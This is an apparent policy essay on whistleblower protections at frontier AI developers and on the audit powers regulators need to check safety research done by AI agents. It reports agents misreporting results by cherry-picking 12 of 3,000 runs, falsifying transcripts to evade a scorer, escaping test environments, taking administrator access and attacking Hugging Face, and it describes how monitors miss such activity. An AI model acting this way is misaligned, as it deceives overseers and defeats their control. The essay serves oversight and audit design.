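| Protection in California | Suspected violation, reported to the Attorney General | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law, reported to the Attorney General | Disclosure to a journalist |
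|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | None in SB 53 |
| Employee in another role | Yes | No | None in SB 53 |
| Contractor | Only if a court treats them as an employee | Only if a court treats them as a covered employee | None in SB 53 |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | None in SB 53 |

### Section 20 of the Illinois Act

The whistleblower section of the Illinois Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same definition of a covered employee and the same two grounds for a report. It also leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place, which helps employees in other roles. Since 2025 the general Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

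The frontier law is weaker on remedies. The Illinois General Assembly left retaliation off the list of violations that can lead to a fine, and the Act gives employees no right to sue. An employee fired for making a report would have to sue under the general law instead. The Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but employees make these reports under Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but an employee might not want to rely on that.

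Illinois courts presume that the state's laws don't apply outside it, so a researcher in San Francisco can't count on section 20. Connecticut has copied much of the California model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and developers must have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027.

### Where an employee can take a report

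SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Illinois law adds the state's emergency management agency to this list. Neither law lists the press or outside reviewers, and it's unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

Leaving out journalists is defensible, because an article about a weak weapons filter could teach readers how to get past it. But a safety researcher's legally protected report of a serious danger could lead to nothing, because the official recipients may have little power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

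Large developers in both states must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company has to update the employee every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though Illinois excludes any officer or director accused in the report. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause, a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation. If only three people worked on a study, the company can probably guess who complained about it. The Institute for Law & AI observes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the employee.

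### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation.

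California makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A covered employee can ask a court for an order against retaliation while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if they win.

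Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for claims. That is a little harsh, because remedies elsewhere in the Labor Code also apply. But the state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation at most, so the cost and publicity of an employee's lawsuit matter much more to a large developer.

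### Nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

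SB 53 and the Illinois Act now forbid contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A developer can still forbid that employee from taking the same information to a newspaper. The laws also don't specify whether someone remains a covered employee after leaving the company. At that point the company can no longer fire them, but it may still sue them or withhold their shares.

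An employee who reports a bad study may need to hand over trade secrets such as experiment logs. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people, including contractors, who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't clearly cover an employee who thinks the research is poor but doesn't suspect a violation.

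Securities law can protect whistleblowers if the company has described its safety research to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule prohibits agreements that stop people from contacting the agency, even at private companies. An outside evaluator who learns that a prospectus relies on a misleading study could therefore have better protection under securities law than under any of the frontier AI statutes.

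Another federal law protects employees of government contractors who tell Congress, among others, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A developer might argue that the danger has to be connected to its government contract. Newsroom America reports that a Senate bill expanding protections for contractors was on the House floor schedule for 30 November 2026.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

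The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An outside evaluator in Paris would therefore be much better protected than one in San Francisco.

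To be protected, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the rules cover it. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers research before a model's release could prevent the Commission from acting on a report, but a reporter who read the law sensibly should still be protected. The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it isn't unlawful. A company that knowingly relied on a worthless safety study might be in breach under that definition.

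Under the directive, people can go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities haven't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would retaliate or fail to act. This seems better than the American approach, because the authorities usually get the first chance to respond but can't keep a report from the public by ignoring it.

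The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Staff of American developers can use it, but a worker fired in California would struggle to rely on a European directive for protection. California's general whistleblower law probably wouldn't help either, because it covers violations of state and federal law, and the AI Act is EU law. The channel's anonymity is likely to be the main protection for most frontier researchers.

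### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, so it would cover many dangers that SB 53 leaves out.

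The bill would cover workers' reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. The committee hadn't acted on the bill by June 2026, and the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

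A researcher could use the bill to report a company for ignoring evidence that its safeguards fail. The bill would be less useful if the evidence were missing, because the researcher would still need to identify a specific danger.

### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman of the New York Times viewed the messages and reported on them on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of their story. Executives replied to the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

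The emails changed nothing, but the law may well have covered them, because they went to people with authority over the employees, whom both SB 53 and the general law accept as recipients. The employees might have struggled to show a danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk. They would have had a better claim if OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its framework, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. Neither law protects the employees' disclosure to the newspaper, which did reach the public.

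OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (in Chinese). A technical report OpenAI had already published in August showed that the company had missed several signs of models escaping their test environments, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The emails add evidence that executives knew about the weak monitoring and decided to go ahead.

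That could matter in court, because California has sued OpenAI over the attack under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, employees may be the state's best way to learn which documents exist.

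### Departures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the initial stage of building a model. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter he posted on X got more than 100 million views within days. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct.

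Coxon warned generally about the race to build powerful AI and didn't identify a flawed study. As a pre-training researcher, he may not have been a covered employee, and a post on X isn't a protected report in any case. He was also due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). California's general law protects employees who testify to a public body holding a hearing, but only when they testify about suspected violations of law.

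LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that his letter was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. A public resignation can persuade legislators to act even if it gives regulators no evidence to check.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Someone in his job would be unusually well placed to compare a published claim with the evidence for it, and would probably count as a covered employee. SB 53 would have protected a report to the Attorney General that a particular claim was false, but it doesn't protect public criticism of a company's culture.

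The most important case for outside review is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR.

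OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The three deny wrongdoing. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that the company had authorised this access for recruiting. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. In their open letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access. The company says it hasn't abandoned its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

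Even if Korbak's account is accurate, California's whistleblower laws wouldn't clearly protect him, because METR isn't a government agency and had no authority over him. Reviewers depend on employees to answer their questions frankly, so any law that requires outside review should protect staff who answer truthfully, even if their answers reveal no violation. Illinois should add this protection before its audits begin in 2028.

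### The test case

Suppose a researcher at the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments sees the computing bill, realises that the other 2,988 are missing from the report, and wants to tell the Attorney General. Leaving experiments out of an internal report doesn't violate SB 53. She would also struggle to describe the omission as a specific and substantial danger, because it shows only that the company doesn't know how often its model deceives people.

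Her position improves once the company makes a claim based on the study. If its quarterly summary for California repeats the agents' result, the company could at first rely on the good-faith exception. That would be much harder if she warns her manager in writing and the company repeats the claim three months later without checking. She could report a suspected false statement to the Attorney General, and California law would protect her whether or not she is a covered employee.

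The Attorney General could then demand all 3,000 logs. Without her report, the state would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

A whistleblower can report that a company's summary of its safety research is misleading only if she knows what the company told the state. These summaries are confidential, and the people who write them may never speak to the people who saw the experiments. A simple fix would be to require companies to show each summary to the researchers whose work it cites.

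### When agents do the research

It was lucky that anyone noticed the computing bill. If people had run the 3,000 experiments, dozens of them might have known about the failures, and one might have objected to the report. Because agents did all the work, there may have been no employee who knew about the other runs, and whistleblower laws don't help when nobody knows there is anything to report.

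Automation may help the company legally. It couldn't claim good faith if its staff had hidden the failed runs, but if agents left them out and nobody noticed, its managers can truthfully say they didn't know. The Attorney General could argue that relying on 20 transcripts was unreasonable, but that is harder to prove than a cover-up.

AI agents might report problems themselves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model, when told to act boldly, contacted regulators and journalists about apparent fraud, including falsified drug-trial data. But a developer controls its agents' training and access to email, and no law stops the developer from switching off an agent that complains. An agent that picked the 12 best runs may also fail to identify that as a problem.

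A more dependable approach would be to make a named employee responsible for each AI-produced study that the company relies on. That person would have to find out how many experiments the agents ran and how the agents chose which to report. The law should treat that person as a covered employee, so that at least one person would know about any runs left out of the study and be legally protected when reporting them.

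## Powers needed to examine research done by AI agents

If AI agents leave failed experiments out of a study and no employee notices, a reviewer has to find the missing experiments without a tip. In the test case, agents ran 3,000 experiments on a training method and reported 12, in which deceptive answers fell from 6% to below 1%. Staff read that report and 20 transcripts. A simple probability calculation shows how little they could have learned from this material and what a reviewer would need in order to learn more.

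### How luck could produce 12 good results

Even if the training method does nothing, the results vary by luck because each run measures deception on a limited set of questions. If each run uses 75 questions and the model deceives 6% of the time, about 1% of runs will contain no deceptive answers (0.94^75 ≈ 0.01) and will look like successes.

At that rate, 3,000 runs would produce about 30 apparent successes, more than enough for a report of 12. The chance of getting fewer than 12 is below one in 10,000. If half the runs had crashed, the rest would still produce about 15 on average.

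This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to produce a good result by chance. Real runs share code and data, so one bug could ruin hundreds of results or make them look better than they are. The 1% figure also depends on the number of questions in each run. If each run had used 500 questions, the measured rate would almost never fall below 1% by chance, and 12 such results would be good evidence that something had changed. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the number of runs and the number of questions in each.

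Someone who reads only the report sees the same 12 results whether or not the method works, but a run registry would let them count the successes across all 3,000 runs. A useless method would produce about 30 successes, whereas 2,000 would be strong evidence that the method works.

Agents sometimes select results in this way. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out research from initial idea to finished paper. They invented a puzzle about sequences of symbols so that the systems couldn't have memorised the answers. Both systems scored their own experiments to decide which to write up, and the scoring favoured experiments that did well on the final test data, even if their earlier results were weak. Today's agents are much more capable, but a better model won't fix this problem if the system around it still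 favours good-looking results.

### How many transcripts to read

If 2% of the transcripts contain a serious error, such as a scoring script that counts evasive answers as honest, the chance that 20 randomly chosen transcripts contain no such error is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A reader would need to read about 150 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of transcripts with a serious error | Chance that a sample of 20 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
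|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

These figures assume a random sample from a large pool and a reader who recognises every error. A reader who recognises only half of them needs about twice as many transcripts. If the agents chose the 20 transcripts, the calculation doesn't apply. Sampling is also a poor way to catch rare sabotage. If an agent tampered with one run out of 3,000, someone who checked 150 would have a 5% chance of finding it.

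Companies' own staff read very little of what their agents write. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. The paper estimates that those 50 represent at most 0.0001% of the activity on Anthropic's main internal platform. The monitors also look for harmful behaviour rather than bad statistics.

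### Access to the model and access to the research

Proposals for outside access often focus on the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper, defines three levels of access, from black-box, where evaluators can only query the model, to white-box, where they can examine its internal workings. Even white-box access in this sense wouldn't reveal that the agents had run 2,988 other experiments.

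*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data and the process that produced the model. But its typical white-box investigator is the company itself, while its typical outside regulator has only black-box access and needs the company's cooperation to see more. A regulator reviewing safety research would need much of the access that the paper associates with the company.

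Brundage and colleagues come closer to this with four "AI Assurance Levels", which also take account of records, staff and time:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | Would they find the missing runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to the model and a few internal documents | Probably not |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Perhaps, if they sampled this study |
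| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system or decision | Probably |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Very likely, even if the company hid them |

The last column applies the levels to the test case. Auditors at level 2 rerun some of the company's evaluations and should be able to detect cherry-picked results, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

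These levels describe what auditors and companies could agree to. A law would have to turn them into duties and powers.

### A duty to keep a run registry

The most important rule would require the company's systems to record every experiment automatically when it starts. Each entry would give the purpose of the run, the agent that started it, the versions of the code and model, the number of test questions, and the result, even if the run crashed, and would link to the agents' transcripts. Agents writing up a study would also have to record which runs they considered and why they left any out.

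A registry of runs would expose selective reporting without requiring much reading, since 3,000 runs would fit in a modest spreadsheet. It should also take little extra work, because agents produce much of the material anyway. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that agents' work can be easier to audit than human work because agents leave logs and written reasoning. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees wouldn't accept.

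Ordinary logs may not be enough for outside reviewers. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, a June 2026 paper on finance, reports that most agent software produces logs adequate for debugging, but that none produced, without extra work, the record of reasons that US credit rules can require. Similarly, a research log might show that an agent opened 3,000 result files and discussed 12 of them in its write-up, but not how it chose those 12. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single recoverable chain from the original request to the final action, as regulations already require for vehicle software.

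Luo and colleagues tested how much records help a language model find flaws in AI-run studies. With only the finished papers, the model judged correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74%. For selective reporting, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. An error rate of 30% is still high, but the model had to infer selective reporting from messy logs, whereas a registry would list every run.

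The nearest existing rule on AI logs is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies, including in China, as converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. These rules mostly concern systems in use, so they don't give a regulator a complete record of a developer's internal experiments. Keeping logs also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the AI Act treats human oversight as a separate duty.

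Medicine offers a closer precedent. US law requires sponsors of many drug trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial. Federal laboratory rules also require researchers to keep the raw data from animal safety studies that support applications to sell drugs.

### The power to copy records

A company or an agent could alter a record after a reviewer asks for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face hack, describes agents researching how to falsify their own transcripts to keep an automated scorer from catching them cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though all the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI said agents later gained administrator access to the computers running the system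 they had used as a message board, and METR couldn't rule out that they had altered messages there.

Reviewers should be able to copy the relevant records as soon as they request them. The copy can stay on the company's premises, on a machine that only the reviewers control. It would let them detect later changes to the company's records and work without the company seeing which files they open. *NovaFabric* (2026) is one of several recent proposals for tamper-evident records of agent runs. Such records would make the copy easier to check.

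Storing text costs little. A transcript of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, takes up about four megabytes, so 3,000 such transcripts would fit on a phone. Model versions are far larger, so a company could keep the ones behind the reported results, a random sample of the others, and the code and settings needed to recreate the rest.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already inspect and copy the records of laboratory studies covered by its rules, but the Illinois Act lets an AI developer forbid its auditor from copying anything.

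### The power to rerun experiments

A reviewer could check the agents' claim by repeating three of the 12 reported runs with new random settings and new questions. If the method does nothing and each run has a 1% chance of looking successful, the chance that at least one of the three will look successful is about 3%. If the method works 80% of the time, that chance is over 99%. A reviewer could therefore learn more from three reruns than from 150 transcripts. The new random settings are essential because a run with the original settings might repeat a lucky result.

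Rerunning an experiment won't expose every flaw. If the scoring script counts evasive answers as honest, a rerun will repeat the error, so the reviewer should also score some answers independently.

Rerunning a $500 experiment three times would cost $1,500, but repeating a full training run for a frontier model could cost many millions, so the reviewer would have to rely on records or a smaller version. The company should normally provide the computers, because moving a frontier model to a government site increases the risk of theft. Government computers would be useful for smaller models, or if the reviewer suspects the company of interfering with the test.

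Existing laws come close to letting an official repeat a developer's training experiment, but none of the rules described here clearly allows it. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission test a model, and notified bodies can run their own tests on the few high-risk systems they assess. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government could order an assessment to reproduce an independent verification organisation's findings.

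METR wants this kind of access for investigating agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposed letting outsiders run the models involved and recreate similar situations. More thorough investigations would involve retraining models without parts of their training data, to see whether those parts had caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

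### Questioning the staff and the agents

Records of what the agents did don't show why staff trusted the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose finding this out through something like an oral examination. An auditor picks a piece of research, studies its records without telling the team responsible, then calls the team in at short notice for perhaps 90 minutes of questions. The team can use AI to find files but not to answer the questions.

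Between them, the staff must thoroughly understand the research design, code and process. They need only be familiar with the findings, and don't have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the field understands. If they can't show that they understand the work, the company pauses any system that depends on it, including one it only uses internally, until someone can. In the test case, the auditor would presumably ask the staff how the agents chose the 12 runs, and people who had read only the report couldn't answer.

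Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. With four employees in each meeting, 17 audits would take about 100 hours of employee time, and the auditors would need much longer to prepare. A team that thoroughly understands a bad study could still pass, so these audits can't replace a check of the data.

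For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, METR received written answers from the company and interviewed key employees. A legal power to interview staff would let a reviewer choose whom to interview even if the company objected. The US Federal Trade Commission can already compel testimony in consumer-protection investigations, and the July FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations access to personnel. A company's lawyers can answer document requests under the EU AI Act, but their answers wouldn't show what the researchers understood when they approved the study.

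Reviewers should also be able to question the agents, if the company has kept the model version that did the research and the information the agents had. An agent's explanation of why it chose the 12 runs may be wrong, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers would learn more by giving the agent 100 invented sets of results, mostly failures, and counting how often it leaves the failures out of its report. This would require only modest computing power, and Article 92 might allow it if the model falls under the Act.

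### Review during internal use

The company in the test case doesn't plan to release its model, so a reviewer who could act only at release would never see the study. The regulator would also need to know where agents' research affects important decisions.

Chan and colleagues suggested that governments collect confidential figures on how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how they allocate computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert their controls. Six months later, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recommended that policymakers consider making companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. They also suggested requiring independent evaluation before internal use or placing outside reviewers inside companies, and pointed to the US agencies that supervise nuclear power and national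 banks as models. The paper's many co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would affect.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to write a reporting standard. Companies would disclose how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion, which decisions only people may make, and any cases where an agent made one of those decisions. These disclosures would help a regulator decide which safety studies to examine, though they wouldn't show whether a particular study was sound.

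A reviewer who finds a serious flaw needs a way to limit the damage while the company responds. In the test case, the regulator could order the company to keep its older safeguards on the model until the review ends. An order to stop using the model would cost the company more and would need stronger evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

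No regulator can supervise agents minute by minute. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The company has to handle such emergencies itself, but an outsider can check beforehand that its staff are able to do so.

### Penalties for missing records

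A registry is useful only if the company can't leave runs out unnoticed. Reviewers could compare it with the computing system's list of jobs. If 5% of jobs were missing from the registry, a random check of 100 jobs from that list would find at least one gap more than 99% of the time. METR did a similar check in its Hugging Face inquiry. It chose 100 messages posted by agents, looked for the transcripts showing who wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

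Some records disappear for innocent reasons. Many of METR's transcripts were incomplete, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. A law could tolerate small, documented losses but count any other missing run as a failure when judging the study. If a company lost 1,000 of its 3,000 records, it would have to defend its claim as if all 1,000 runs had failed. This would work better than a fine alone, because losing bad results could never improve the company's case.

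Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. The FDA won't consider a laboratory study in support of a drug application if the laboratory refuses an inspection. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but that doesn't help if the company's system deletes old logs every month. The law therefore has to require companies to keep the records before it can punish their loss.

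### Too much data and too few people

The most obvious objection to these powers is that AI agents produce too much text for people to review. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and the agents generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much.

A reviewer could settle most of the test case by counting the runs and repeating three experiments, without reading everything. But even a sample of the transcripts can be too much to read. At half an hour each, 150 transcripts would take 75 hours, or about two weeks' work, and a regulator reviewing 120 such studies a year would need five or six full-time readers. A transcript of a million tokens takes one person about 50 hours to read, so 150 of those would take more than four years.

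The regulator therefore needs statisticians, engineers who can write search tools, and people who understand safety experiments. A team of 20 or 30 could probably examine a few important studies at each leading developer every year, but not all of its research. The European AI Office already has more safety staff than that, though they have many other duties.

### Using AI to read AI's work

Reviewers will have to use AI for much of the reading, and relying on one AI system to find another's mistakes is risky. In METR's Hugging Face inquiry, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents had taken part in the attack under investigation.

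The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case where the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

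Even so, METR thought the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. An imperfect AI reader can save a lot of work if people check the transcripts it flags. Suppose 60 of 3,000 transcripts contain serious errors, and the AI catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers would have 201 transcripts to check, 54 of them with serious errors. If they instead read 201 transcripts at random, they would expect to find about four with serious errors.

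The AI would still miss six, and its real error rate might be much worse. Reviewers can measure that rate by planting known flaws among the transcripts. American airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process test samples whose correct results they don't know. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for a company's whole monitoring system, including its human reviewers. They warn that people and models may both do better when they suspect a test, so the results are probably too optimistic. No company has publicly reported running such tests on its human reviewers.

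Using a model from a different developer would also help, because it is less likely to share the original agents' blind spots. The most important conclusions should rest on evidence that people can check directly, such as the number of successful runs.

### Security and slower safety research

If reviewers used a rival developer's model, the company's secrets might pass through a competitor's servers. They could instead run a model with downloadable weights on an isolated computer at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting the "clean rooms" that companies use before mergers, where a few people can analyse confidential data under strict controls.

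Attackers also target reviewers. According to METR, someone stole one of its access keys for public models earlier this year, and attackers later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information. These incidents strengthen the case for keeping the records on the developer's premises.

Inspections could also slow down safety research. Researchers might avoid risky experiments if every failure could lead to an interview, or a company might do less safety research so that it had less to defend. Anthropic says Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and requiring a person to approve every experiment would make them wait longer.

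The law could let researchers experiment without permission and require a review only when the company relies on a study, for example in a risk assessment. The registry would record their work automatically as they went. A failed experiment should never count as a violation. The law should also require companies to have evidence for their important safety claims before they use a model extensively, so that they can't avoid review by doing no research.

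Some delay would remain, and some of it would be useful. If the training method in the test case doesn't work, finding out early would keep the safety team from basing its next 3,000 experiments on it.
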